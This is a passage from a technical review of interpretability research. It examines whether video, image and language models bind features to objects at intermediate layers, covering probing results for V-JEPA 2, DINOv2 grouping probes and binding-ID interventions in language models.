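The results for V-JEPA 2 are the most damaging to the claim, because the predictor experiment used a model from that family. On MVP, a small neural network trained as a probe got 51.56 per cent of the pairs right at a depth of 0.25 and 86.31 per cent at the last layer. Punzo and colleagues tried three kinds of probe on both benchmarks, and V-JEPA 2's last layer was best in five of the six cases. Over all five encoders, the best depth was 0.5 in 6 of the 30 comparisons, about 0.75 in 13, and 1 in 11. The four depths tested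 could have missed a peak at 0.6, but they would have revealed a marked decline between the middle and the output, and V-JEPA 2 mostly shows no such decline.

The diffusion models fit the claim better. Esmati and colleagues say that their results agree with the earlier study and that they reproduced its curve for V-JEPA 2. A linear probe on the compressed video that the diffusion model receives as input scored 50 per cent, while the best layer of one model, WAN, reached 88.9 per cent, so the information becomes accessible inside the network. However, the two studies agree only if "intermediate depth" is read broadly. The best layers sit around 0.7 of the way through the network, about twice as deep as the jump in V-JEPA 2, and two of the three fall outside the middle third.

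The small VideoMAE shows no jump. Alam found 69.80 per cent accuracy at layer 0 and 70.14 per cent at layer 5, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Accuracy then fell to 62.14 per cent at layer 7 (relative depth 0.64). Alam describes this as consistent with the one-third finding, but to me it looks more like a plateau that starts at the first layer. The model is small and its best score is modest, so it may never develop whatever produces the jump in larger models.

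IntPhys2 has produced conflicting results. Musa and colleagues found flat curves near chance, and suggest that the benchmark's conditions are too complex for these models' representations. Punzo and colleagues, however, found that V-JEPA 2's accuracy rose from 16 per cent at a depth of 0.25 to 54.24 per cent at 0.75. They counted a scene as correct only if both of its possible videos scored higher than both of its impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six, so V-JEPA 2 rose from chance to far above it. The scoring may explain part of the conflict, because ranking four videos of the same scene removes the differences between scenes, which Musa and colleagues' score doesn't appear to do.

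It's also unclear how much scores on these benchmarks depend on motion. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each video, which destroys any trajectory, scores on MVP fell by 25 to 48 percentage points with the small neural network as the probe. But on IntPhys2, two of the three probes for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the model, scored exactly the same on shuffled and ordered frames, so those two scores cannot depend on which way anything was moving.

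*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports 96 per cent accuracy for direction as early as layer 4 of V-JEPA 2 Large, at a relative depth of 0.17. Joseph's team did find moderate scores before the jump when averaging over patches, and choosing among eight directions is easier than predicting an exact angle. Even so, 96 per cent is hard to reconcile with direction being inaccessible until layer 8, so the sharpness of the jump may depend a good deal on the probe.

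Physical information is usually hard to read in the earliest layers of large video models, as the conjecture predicts. The conjecture depends equally on that information becoming harder to read again towards the output, but this decline is far less general.

### What the predictor's success requires

A predictor can extract much more information from a layer than a linear probe can. Everything in the middle layers comes from layer 0, so a powerful enough predictor could reconstruct whatever it needed from layer 0 alone. This predictor's good score at layer 0 suggests that it can reconstruct much of it. The graph of the results runs from 80 to 100 per cent, so the best and worst layers seem to be less than 20 points apart.

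That leaves a real but limited advantage for the middle layers. They may have discarded unpredictable detail that layer 0 still contains, or they may represent direction in a convenient format. Tighter binding could also explain the advantage, but to favour that explanation we would need some reason to think that the test requires binding.

IntPhys, as described above, gives only weak support for this claim. Suppose a cube goes behind a screen and a ball comes out. A model could detect the violation from the features alone, because the list of shapes in the scene has changed. Binding becomes necessary if, say, a red cube and a blue ball go behind the screen and a blue cube and a red ball come out, because the colours and shapes are the same and only their pairing has changed. A disappearance, a change of shape or an impossible reappearance need not involve such a swap. Scenes with several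 objects probably do require some tracking of which object is which, so I think the test has some relevance, but a model could do well on it with fairly loose binding.

There is also some evidence that the layers where physics is easiest to read aren't the ones that matter most to a model's behaviour. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while a diffusion model generated a video, then used their probes to judge how implausible the result was. In WAN, noise in layers 3 to 5 (relative depths of 0.10 to 0.17) did the most damage, although physics was most readable at layer 22. In another model, LTX-Video, the early and late layers mattered most and the middle ones least. Noise in an early layer can disrupt more of the network, which alone could explain the WAN result but not the sensitivity of LTX-Video's late layers.

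Alam claims more direct evidence for the middle layers. Adding a vector from the layer 5 probe to the activations shifted the probe's output towards "possible" or "impossible" when Alam added it at layers 0 to 5, but never at layers 6 to 11. Alam takes this to show that the relevant representation is localised at layer 5 and before. However, the probe's output depends only on activations at layer 5, which the network has already computed before it reaches layer 6. The same cut-off would therefore appear in any network, whether or not the representation was localised in those layers.

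### Whether the last layers let go of objects

A network's last layers plausibly adapt to its training objective. The effect of a deeper decoder on masked autoencoders, discussed earlier, is evidence for this, and the difference between VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2 in Punzo's results could be too. VideoMAE-v2, which has to supply what a decoder needs to reconstruct pixels, most often did best at half depth, while V-JEPA 2, which predicts learned representations, most often did best at the end. Punzo and colleagues warn that the two families also differ in their training data and optimisation, so the objective may not be the cause. If it is, the evidence for the conjecture is mixed, because the objective shapes the last layers but doesn't seem to remove physical information from them in V-JEPA 2.

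A more basic difficulty is that the training objective seems to reward binding. Suppose a training clip shows a red ball rolling left and a blue ball rolling right, and the hidden blocks include the places where the balls end up. The predictor can reliably fill in the block on the left only if the encoder's output links red with leftward motion. If the output held only "red, blue, left, right", the predictor could not determine which colour belonged there, and the training error would go up. Training the model to predict hidden blocks therefore also pushes the encoder to keep colour and direction together in its output, since that output is all the predictor gets.

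This means that "the last layers serve the objective" is a poor reason to expect binding to loosen there, unless one can show that the objective can be met without the pairing. It doesn't show that the last layer binds tightly, because natural videos may seldom contain clips where the pairing matters this much, and the predictor might use a format that linear probes decode poorly.

Joseph's own measurements suggest that the way direction is encoded changes in the last layers. Joseph estimated how many independent features carry direction by training a probe, removing the part of the activations it had used, training another on what was left, and repeating this until the probes failed. It took roughly 40 to 50 probes in the zone and up to 80 near the output. Direction is therefore still present in the last layers, regardless of how well a single probe scores there, but it is spread over more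 of the activation space.

### Which ball is moving left

Even if these difficulties were resolved and physical information did peak in the middle third of every video model, the conclusion about binding would still need evidence that the middle layers represent which object has which velocity. A video of one ball cannot provide that evidence, as explained earlier.

Properties that don't belong to an object can also peak at intermediate depth. Musa and colleagues found that camera motion was most readable at relative depths of 0.6 to 0.7. When the camera pans, the whole image shifts, so there is no object to bind the motion to. If video models generally represent movement best at that depth, a rolling ball's motion would produce the same curve whether or not the model bound it to the ball.

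The most relevant evidence in the original study is how the encoding of direction changes at the jump. Joseph and colleagues trained separate probes on individual patches of the single-ball videos. Before the jump, particular locations hold fragments of information about direction, but no single patch holds enough to determine it. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large (relative depths 0.30 and 0.35), many individual patches abruptly begin to encode the direction on their own, and a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half.

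This can easily be read as evidence against the conjecture, which requires binding to get tighter at the depth where binding by location seems to get looser. In the early layers, the fragments stay where the ball is, so their location shows which object's motion they describe. After the jump, direction is spread redundantly across the frame, apparently including patches some way from the ball. If the clip contained a second ball rolling the other way, a patch between them might carry both directions, and its location would no longer show which direction belonged to which ball.

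The jump may still supply an ingredient that binding needs. A probe that works equally well in both halves of the frame has found a single code for "moving left", which is the kind of common format that Greff and colleagues wanted for features. A network could attach such a code to any object, which it could not easily do with fragments that mean different things in different places. However, videos with one ball cannot show whether each copy of "moving left" also carries a mark for its ball.

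When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between all patches up to 11 apart, a probe on the average of all the patches still reached an R² of 0.91 for direction. The probes on single patches fell from 0.72 to below 0, which is worse than always guessing the mean direction. They could no longer recover the ball's direction at any particular place, but the score from the averaged patches barely reflected this loss. Most of the curves over depth in these studies come from averages of this kind, so they could miss a similar loss.

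One experiment in the original study used CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos in which several objects of various colours, shapes and materials move and collide. There are 48 kinds of object, such as a blue metal cube, and the researchers trained a separate probe to predict the velocity of each kind. This comes much closer to a test of binding, since the probe for the blue metal cube must predict that object's motion and not its neighbours'. The curves rise at about the same depth as in the single-ball videos, across both model families.

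The scores, though, are low. The graphs end at an R² of about 0.35 for individual kinds of object and about 0.2 for averages over all cubes, cylinders or spheres, compared with 0.97 for the single-ball videos. Low scores could have causes unrelated to binding, such as collisions that change an object's direction partway through the clip. But a network with no binding at all could also produce scores in this range.

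To see why, suppose a layer records only the sum of the velocities of the n moving objects in a clip:

S = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

This is the motion equivalent of adding up feature vectors, and it contains nothing about which velocity belongs to which object. But the velocity of the blue cube is one of the terms, so S still gives some information about it. If the velocities are independent, average zero and vary equally, the best linear guess at v₁ is S/n, and its R² is

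R² = 1/n

A probe for the blue cube would score 0.33 with three moving objects and 0.20 with five. Probes for the other objects would score the same, because they would read the same sum. The score would also rise at the depth where motion direction became readable, because the sum becomes readable there too.

The CLEVRER curves are therefore compatible with both tight binding that the probes read poorly and no binding. Telling these apart would require checking whether the blue cube's probe changes its answer when only some other object changes direction. It would change if the probe reads the sum rather than the cube's own velocity.

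## Joint coding and object grouping in image networks

The CLEVRER scores do not show whether video models keep each velocity with its object. Researchers cannot test this with still images, which contain no motion, but they have tracked two related properties through the layers of image networks. In joint coding, a network's response to one feature, such as colour, depends on another, such as shape. In object grouping, the network represents that two patches belong to the same object. The claim about velocity would be more plausible if either property reliably peaked in the middle layers.

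### Colour and form in convolutional networks

Before vision transformers, most image networks were convolutional. Each unit responds to a small region of the layer below, and the network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) studied five convolutional networks trained to classify photographs of objects.

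Taylor and Xu showed each network 50 objects in 12 colours of equal average brightness and saturation, and recorded the activations at six to nine layers. For each object, they measured how similar the activations were for every pair of colours. These 66 numbers make up the object's colour space. They show, for example, whether a layer's response to a red hat is more like its response to an orange hat or a blue one. Taylor and Xu then correlated the colour spaces of different objects. A correlation of 1 means that the colours relate to one another in the same way whatever the object, so the layer codes colour independently of form. A lower correlation means more joint coding.

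In the first layer (relative depth 0), the average correlation was above 0.98 in all five networks. It stayed high in the lower layers and fell from the middle layers towards the output. *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2019) had already reported the same pattern in AlexNet, one of the five, using 540 objects in 36 colours.

The decline was much smaller in untrained networks, so most of it comes from training. It doesn't depend on learning the typical colours of objects, such as yellow for bananas, because a network trained on images repainted in random artistic styles showed it too. Plain bars at 12 orientations gave the same result as complicated objects. The decline also doesn't seem to be a side effect of weakening colour coding, because the untrained networks had the weakest colour coding of all, yet their colour spaces stayed more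 alike.

Joint coding therefore rises with depth and does not peak in the middle layers. If it were a good measure of binding, these networks would be evidence against the claim.

### Why joint coding does not settle which features share an object

Each of Taylor and Xu's images contained one object, so a list of the features present was enough to identify it. Such images also can't distinguish between two kinds of joint code that behave very differently when there are two objects. One kind is the sum of tensor products described earlier. The other adds up the colours, adds up the shapes, and multiplies the totals:

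[v(red) + v(blue)] ⊗ [v(square) + v(circle)]

This total is the same for the scene with the red square and the scene with the red circle, so it gives no information about which scene is present. But if the image contains only a red square, both codes produce v(red) ⊗ v(square). When objects appear alone, a network of the second kind could have a unit that responds to a red square but not to a red circle or a blue square, and the network could still confuse the two scenes.

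The correlation measure can also miss a code that does bind. In the tensor product code, the similarity between a red square and a blue square is

[v(red) ⊗ v(square)] · [v(blue) ⊗ v(square)] = [v(red) · v(blue)] × [v(square) · v(square)]

If every shape vector has length 1, the last factor is always 1 and shape has no effect. Every object then has the same colour space, so a standard binding code looks as if it represents colour and shape fully independently. This holds exactly for dot products, and also for the correlations that Taylor and Xu used if the elements of each vector average zero. Taylor and Xu similarly acknowledge that individual units could respond to particular combinations of colour and form while the relations among colours across the whole layer stay the same.

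Binding can also occur when the early layers code features independently. In the first convolutional layer, the units that respond to red and the units that respond to the square's edges cover the same part of the image. A later layer could pair them by location, without any unit whose response to colour depends on shape.

### A probe for patches of the same object

Li and colleagues tested grouping on photographs that contain many objects. Their main probe takes the activation vectors of two patches, x and y, and computes

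P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The matrix W and the number b are learned during training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term xᵀWy multiplies each element of x by each element of y, weights the products by W, and adds them up. W is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't affect the result.

A linear probe would fail here, as it did with the matrix code, because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. Two same-object pairs would therefore have the same total score as two mixed pairs made from the same four patches. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did better than the linear one from the middle layers onwards. It also did better than probes that first assigned each patch to a class or a particular object and then compared the assignments.

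The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with an outline around each object. Each image was divided into 1,369 patches, and most pairs of patches came from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

| Model | Relative depth of the peak | Accuracy at the peak | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
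| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| Supervised (ImageNet labels) | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| MAE | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

The peaks are spread over most of the network, but several mean little. Accuracy in CLIP and the supervised model was nearly flat across layers, so their peaks, at relative depths of 0.65 and 0.39, could easily have fallen elsewhere. MAE barely beat the baseline. A much simpler rule, a single threshold on the distance between two patches' activations, reached 77.16 per cent. Only the DINOv2 models show a clear rise, and all four peak in the last quarter of the network, later than we would expect from the conjecture about velocity.

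Overall accuracy also combines the ability to tell classes apart with the ability to tell apart objects of the same class. A layer needs only a rough idea of what each patch shows to distinguish sky from road, but it needs some way of marking individual objects to distinguish one parked car from the next. Pairs from different classes are probably much more common in ADE20K, so a layer could score well by sorting patches into classes. Even perfect grouping would not show which features belong together, which Huang and colleagues measure as conditional binding information.

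### Two identical red cars

To separate the two abilities, Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied their ADE20K-trained probes to every layer of DINOv2-Large. In the early layers, the probes grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as those on a red car and on the boat's red hull. In the middle layers, they increasingly grouped patches of the same individual car. Towards the output, they treated all the red cars as one object. Li and colleagues conclude that binding emerges in the middle of the network and is progressively lost towards the output.

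This is the closest result in image models to the claim about velocity. A simpler image of two identical cars and a boat shows how the change happens. As depth increased, pairs of patches from the same car correctly scored higher. Pairs from different cars correctly scored close to 0 before layer 12 (relative depth 0.52), but their scores then gradually rose, and many were close to 1 by the last layer.

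Li and colleagues suggest that the network discards precise positions once it no longer needs them. They prove that if two identical patches also had the same position code, attention would give them identical outputs, so only position can separate exact duplicates. They also trained probes to read each patch's coordinates, and their error rose markedly at layer 21 (relative depth 0.91). But the two cars start to merge around the middle of the network, well before that jump, so something else probably starts the merging.

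The probe's training also matters. Photographs almost never contain exact duplicates, so training on ADE20K does little to teach a probe how a layer separates them. If class becomes easier to read in later layers, the probe will rely on it more, since class is usually a good guide to whether two patches belong to the same object. The probe would then assign the cars to one object even if the layer still held the information needed to tell them apart.

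In another experiment, Li and colleagues used four identical cars, each aligned in the same way with the grid of patches. They subtracted the activations of each patch of car A from those of the matching patches of cars B, C and D. The differences formed three clusters, one for each car, which they take as evidence of a compact code for individual objects. But the patches of any one car are all the same distance and direction from their counterparts in car A. If the network encoded position as a linear function of the coordinates, the differences would form the same clusters even if the network did not group patches into cars.

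### Whether the network uses the grouping

Li and colleagues also intervened on the part of the activations that their probe reads, which they call the binding component. They worked at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large (relative depth 0.78), where the probe was most accurate. In one experiment, they shuffled the component among the patches of an image. In another, they partly or completely replaced each patch's component with the average for its object, using the true outlines of the objects.

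They then retrained simple classifiers to divide the images into regions by class or by individual object. The score is the overlap between a predicted region and the true one as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over regions. For the shuffled versions, they also measured the DINO loss, the part of the model's training error that compares student and teacher.

| Change to the binding component | Regions by class | Regions by individual | DINO loss |
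|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |
| Halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Object's average only | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Complete shuffling cut the score for individuals by a fifth and the score for classes by about a ninth. Substituting the object's average improved the score for individuals and slightly lowered the score for classes. Both results suggest that the component is more closely related to individuals than to classes, although the improvement was under two points even with the true outlines supplied.

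The rise in the DINO loss suggests that the later layers use something in this component. However, shuffling any sizeable part of the activations among patches would probably raise the loss somewhat, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random component of the same size. They acknowledge that they assume the probe separates binding cleanly from other features, that they do not claim binding causes better performance on downstream tasks, and that segmentation is the only such task they tested.

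They found weaker evidence in the attention weights that the network uses this grouping. In the middle layers, patches attended somewhat more to patches that the probe assigned to the same object, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 in their two examples. They shuffled only layer 18, so the interventions can't show whether the network depends more on grouping there or in the middle layers.

### Heads that follow contours

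One cue for grouping image patches into objects is continuity. If an edge runs smoothly from one patch into the next, the patches probably show the same object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for this cue in seven 12-layer vision transformers.

They made images of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, and trained Li's quadratic probe to detect whether two patches came from the same blob. Colour, texture and class could not help, since both blobs shared them. They then tested the probe on images scrambled in two ways, either by rotating each blob patch in place or by shuffling the patches within their blob. Both kept the contents of the patches intact but broke the outline.

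On intact blobs, probes on the best layer of each model were right between 90.4 and 99.0 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50.1 per cent. On scrambled blobs, the models reached 81 to 87 per cent. Continuity therefore seems to help, but most of the performance remains without it, presumably because nearby patches usually belong together. Some of the drop could come from the scrambled blobs looking unfamiliar, since the probes had trained only on intact ones.

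Tartaglini and Lepori looked for the source of the effect by sliding one patch of a blob's edge in and out of alignment with its neighbours. They looked for attention heads that attended to the patch most when the edge lined up, and divided that attention by the attention to the same patch after rotation. The heads with high ratios were mostly in the first four layers (relative depth 0 to 0.27). Heads that scored highly on blobs also tended to score highly on open curves and natural objects, with an average correlation of 0.66.

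Finally, they replaced the output of each of the five most sensitive heads below each probe with that head's average. In each model, for at least one layer, this hurt the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. The difference was typically larger than when they removed random heads from the same layers. They call these results positive but "somewhat preliminary", partly because many models have more than five sensitive heads and some of the random sets probably included them.

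In several models, the probe's accuracy rises at about the depth of the contour heads, which suggests that grouping begins early. A middle layer could then show better grouping because it receives the output of these heads, but this doesn't explain why grouping would decline in later layers.

### Distance and class

A probe can score well on pairs of patches from the same object without being able to hold a large object together, because most such pairs are close to each other. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by one independent researcher, measured how the probe's answers change with distance. The model is

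P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance, in patches, between two patches of the same object. The probability the probe assigns to "same object" starts near a + c and declines towards a floor of c. The length λ sets how fast it declines.

In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability at a relative depth of 0.26 was 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart. For objects of more than 64 patches, it fell to 0.50 at the greatest distances. The curves for objects of different sizes were almost the same, so distance explains most of the probe's poorer performance on large objects. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, in CLIP, and on a second set of photographs, COCO.

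Singal concedes that some decline is expected, since neighbouring patches have similar activations, and puts more weight on the floor. But the floor is evidence of grouping only if equally distant patches of different objects score lower. On COCO it was 0.43, and the probes had trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so they rated distant patches of one object as slightly more likely to belong to different objects. The decline may also be partly a sign of a good probe, because distant patches are less likely to share an object and a probe that can read position should score them lower.

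A second measure, the same-class gap, is more relevant to the red cars. It is the probe's accuracy at separating objects of different classes minus its accuracy at separating objects of the same class, so a large gap means that the probe confuses objects of the same class much more often. Singal measured the gap at four depths in the large versions of two models, with object size held constant.

| Relative depth | Same-class gap, DINOv2 | Same-class gap, DINOv3 |
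|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.7 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.52 | 13.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.78 | 6.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 1.00 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

The distance curve also develops at different depths in the two models. An exponential fits it well in the first quarter of DINOv3's layers, but only in the last third of DINOv2's. The models differ in how they encode position, among other things. Singal calls the findings on depth exploratory.

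### Whether grouping by class grows or shrinks

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found that the probe merged red cars more and more from the middle of DINOv2-Large to its output. Singal found that confusion between members of a class was worst at the middle of the same model, and that the gap had shrunk by more than two thirds by the output.

Some of the conflict could come from the measures. Li and colleagues looked at the probe's scores for particular pairs, whereas Singal reports the gap between the rates at which the probe separates different-class and same-class pairs. Suppose those rates were 95 and 81.5 per cent in the middle of the network, and 80 and 76 per cent at the output. The gap would fall from 13.5 points to 4 even though the probe had become worse at separating members of a class. This is possible because Singal's results by depth give only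 the gap. It would not fully reconcile the two studies, because in Li's image the late layers merged the cars with one another but not with the boat, which corresponds to a large gap.

Differences between the images are a more promising explanation. Two people in a photograph differ in clothes, posture and lighting, and a late layer could use those differences to separate them after it had lost their exact positions. Identical cars have no such differences. If so, late layers would confuse duplicates while separating ordinary members of a class fairly well. The third car doesn't fit this explanation well, because the late layers merged it with the others even though it was a different make. But it was also red, and one image is little evidence of how the network treats cars in general.

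Sampling only four layers probably matters less. Four layers are too few to locate a peak, so the true maximum for DINOv2 could be well to either side of 0.52. But the drop from 13.5 to 6.8 points is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most half a point at those two depths. Unless something unusual happens in the layers between, the gap shrinks in the second half of DINOv2.

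Singal interprets the curves as a shift from grouping by class to grouping by location, the reverse of what Li and colleagues describe, partly because the fitted floor in DINOv2 falls almost to zero at the output. This estimate is fragile because it is mostly an extrapolation to distances that few objects span. At the output, λ is 15.7 patches, so the declining part of the curve is still at 38 per cent of its starting value at a distance of 15 patches.

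### Individuals in the late layers

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) tests more strictly whether late layers can distinguish members of a class. It compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs that span two objects of the same class in the same photograph, matched for distance and direction. For example, two patches three columns apart on one zebra are compared with two patches three columns apart on different zebras. Neither class nor distance can then separate the two kinds of pair. The study measures how well the network's own computations distinguish them, without training a probe. The score is the probability that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance.

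The similarity of two patches' activations was a poor guide to object grouping, scoring between 0.55 and 0.63 on held-out photographs across eight models, even at the best layer. The attention between two patches in certain heads was a much better guide, scoring 0.795 in the best head of DINOv2-Base. This head is in layer 10 of 12 (relative depth 0.82), where the red-car results would suggest that individuals are merging.

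The heads seem to work by location. The study defines a patch's address as the average position of the places that the patch attends to. Patches of one object, such as a person's head and torso, tend to share an address even if they look different. To test how the heads handle duplicates, the study pasted two identical zebras onto a background. In all nine combinations of zebra and background, the two copies had separate addresses in DINOv2 and DINOv3. When one zebra was moved, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other's moved by 1.0. Attention to nearby patches alone would not explain the results on photographs, because an artificial attention map of that kind scored only 0.518.

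This undermines the idea that late layers have lost the distinction between identical objects. An attention head computes its queries and keys from the activations it receives, so the information must still be in those activations. The match between a query and a key is a quadratic comparison of two patches, much like Li's probe, so a quadratic probe trained on pairs of the same class might have distinguished the red cars in later layers. The model sizes differ, since the zebra test used the Base versions, but the study also found a strong head in DINOv2-Large at a relative depth of 0.91. That head scored 0.955 at identifying whether two body parts belonged to the same person, based on where its queries would direct attention.

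Li's description fits the patches' ordinary activations better, though. When the study clustered patches by DINOv2's final activations, the clusters matched the true objects with a score of 0.289, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering by image position alone scored slightly higher, at 0.325, and clustering by part of the selected head's queries scored 0.615. So by the end of the network, a simple comparison of activations distinguishes members of the same class poorly, even though a particular head a few layers earlier separates them well.

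The study also edited the head. It took a patch on person A and changed its query to target the same region as the query of a patch on person B. The patch's attention to B minus its attention to A, which can range from −1 to 1, rose from −0.50 to 0.22, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. But in two later heads, the same patch still attended more to A, so the edited head is probably not the only part of the network that tracks which person a patch belongs to.

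### Training objectives and the depth of the peak

Li and colleagues found strong grouping in DINOv2 and almost none in MAE, and concluded that grouping depends on the training objective. The depth at which grouping peaks might also depend on the objective. The table compares their peaks with the depth of the best head in *Objects as Addresses*, and gives that head's score on COCO.

| Model | Peak of the probe (Li and colleagues) | Best head (*Objects as Addresses*) | Score of that head |
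|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.738 |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.746 |
| Supervised | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.609 |
| MAE | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.765 |

The two columns describe models of different sizes, except for DINOv2, but size is unlikely to explain the disagreement over MAE. The probe on MAE peaked near the input at an accuracy barely above the baseline, whereas MAE's best head is in the last layer and has the highest score in the table. Tartaglini and Lepori also found that MAE did best of their models on blobs, at 99.0 per cent, but Singal got a score of 0.54 from MAE on COCO, close to chance.

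The difference probably comes from what the tests require. MAE did badly when pairs came from a mixture of classes, where recognising classes helped, and well when every comparison was between identical blobs or members of one class. It may be poor at representing class in a form that a probe can decode, but good at distinguishing individuals. If so, the DINOv2 peaks in the last quarter of the network could partly reflect how easily classes can be recognised there. The supervised model's figures are less informative, because its probe curve was flat and *Objects as Addresses* usually selected a different head, at 0.73, when it divided the selection images differently.

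DINOv3 is just as hard to place, because Singal found its distance curve well formed at a relative depth of 0.26 but its best head for telling individuals apart at 0.82. The four DINOv2 models were trained with broadly similar methods, yet they peak at depths from 0.77 in the largest to 1.00 in the smallest. Because peak depth varies this much within one family, a difference in peak depth between two models is weak evidence that their training objectives caused it.

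## Attributes bound to entities in language and vision-language models

Most of the evidence from image networks comes from probes, whereas research on language models relies more on interventions, including edits to binding IDs. Some of these interventions also show at which layers the binding information matters.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts about two people and two countries. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. The model has to pair each person with a country before it can answer Paris or Bangkok.

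They propose that the model marks each pair by adding a vector for its binding ID to the activations of both words:

Alice: v(Alice) + p₁

France: v(France) + c₁

Bob: v(Bob) + p₂

Thailand: v(Thailand) + c₂

The vectors p₁ and c₁ can differ, as long as the model matches them with each other. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches his.

Researchers can estimate the difference between c₁ and c₂, although they cannot observe either one separately. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first. The countries cancel out, which leaves c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the activations of France and subtracting it from those of Thailand swaps the two IDs, so France becomes v(France) + c₂ and matches Bob.

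The table shows how often LLaMA 30B then gave the answer that was right according to the original text.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means the model gave the other person's city almost every time. If the edit had only erased the pairing, the model would have had to guess, and accuracy would have been about 50 per cent. Exchanging both sets of IDs restores the original matches, and accuracy recovers. The edit therefore changes the pairing but leaves the people and countries intact, as required to test whether a network uses binding.

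A code of this kind would be invisible to some of the probes in the video studies. Adding up the activations of all four words gives

v(Alice) + p₁ + v(France) + c₁ + v(Bob) + p₂ + v(Thailand) + c₂

If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the sum would contain the same eight terms. The pairing depends entirely on which terms share a token, so no probe could recover it from an average over tokens, but a probe that compared individual tokens could recover it fully. Joseph and colleagues mostly averaged over tokens, so if V-JEPA 2 marked its objects with binding IDs, most of their curves would not show the IDs at any depth.

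Binding IDs also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, removing the IDs reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, about chance. IDs estimated from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for IDs estimated from the same kind of text as the one being tested.

But models do not always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, one text labelled the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another swapped the letters. Feng and Steinhardt copied the activations at the end of each option from one text to the other. Both texts had the same words in the same order at those positions, so exchanging binding IDs should have made no difference. Yet the copying almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. These activations apparently held the letter and the option together.

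These experiments replaced or edited a token's activations at every layer at once, so they show that the model uses binding IDs but not at which layers it uses them.

### A code for order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box Z contains the". They took the activations at the box's letter in that sentence and looked for the directions along which these varied most over 1,000 texts. In the middle layers, one of these directions tracked the box's place in the list.

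Moving the activation along this direction moved the answer down the list. For Box Z, one step changed the answer from coffee to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. The steps were only roughly even. In this text, the third step produced the map again, and the model never answered with the fourth object, a coat.

The code records the order of the pairs rather than the position of each word. When Dai and colleagues added filler words at the start of the text, the position of every later word shifted, but the code hardly changed.

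In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the edit had a strong effect at layers 7 to 15 (relative depth 0.23 to 0.48) and the strongest at layer 8 (0.26). That peak comes before the middle third of the network and applies only to the box's letter in the final sentence. Dai and colleagues did not study how the model encodes order when it first reads the list.

It is also unclear how far this code should count as binding. When Dai and colleagues wrote texts that mentioned an apple and a box without saying that one was in the other, the codes for the objects and boxes lined up almost as well as before. A model can use order to answer the question, because the first object is in the first box, but finding the code does not show that the model represents a relationship between the object and the box. Probes for object grouping have a similar weakness, since they can do well by relying on the distance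 between patches.

### Three routes to an answer

With seven pairs, order only partly explained the model's answers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. It concludes that order is only a partial explanation because language models combine three ways of finding a bound entity.

They gave the model two texts chosen so that the three ways would lead to different answers. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations of the last token from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

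| Route | What the copied activations specify | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to pie | Pie |

If the copying had no effect, the model would still answer tea.

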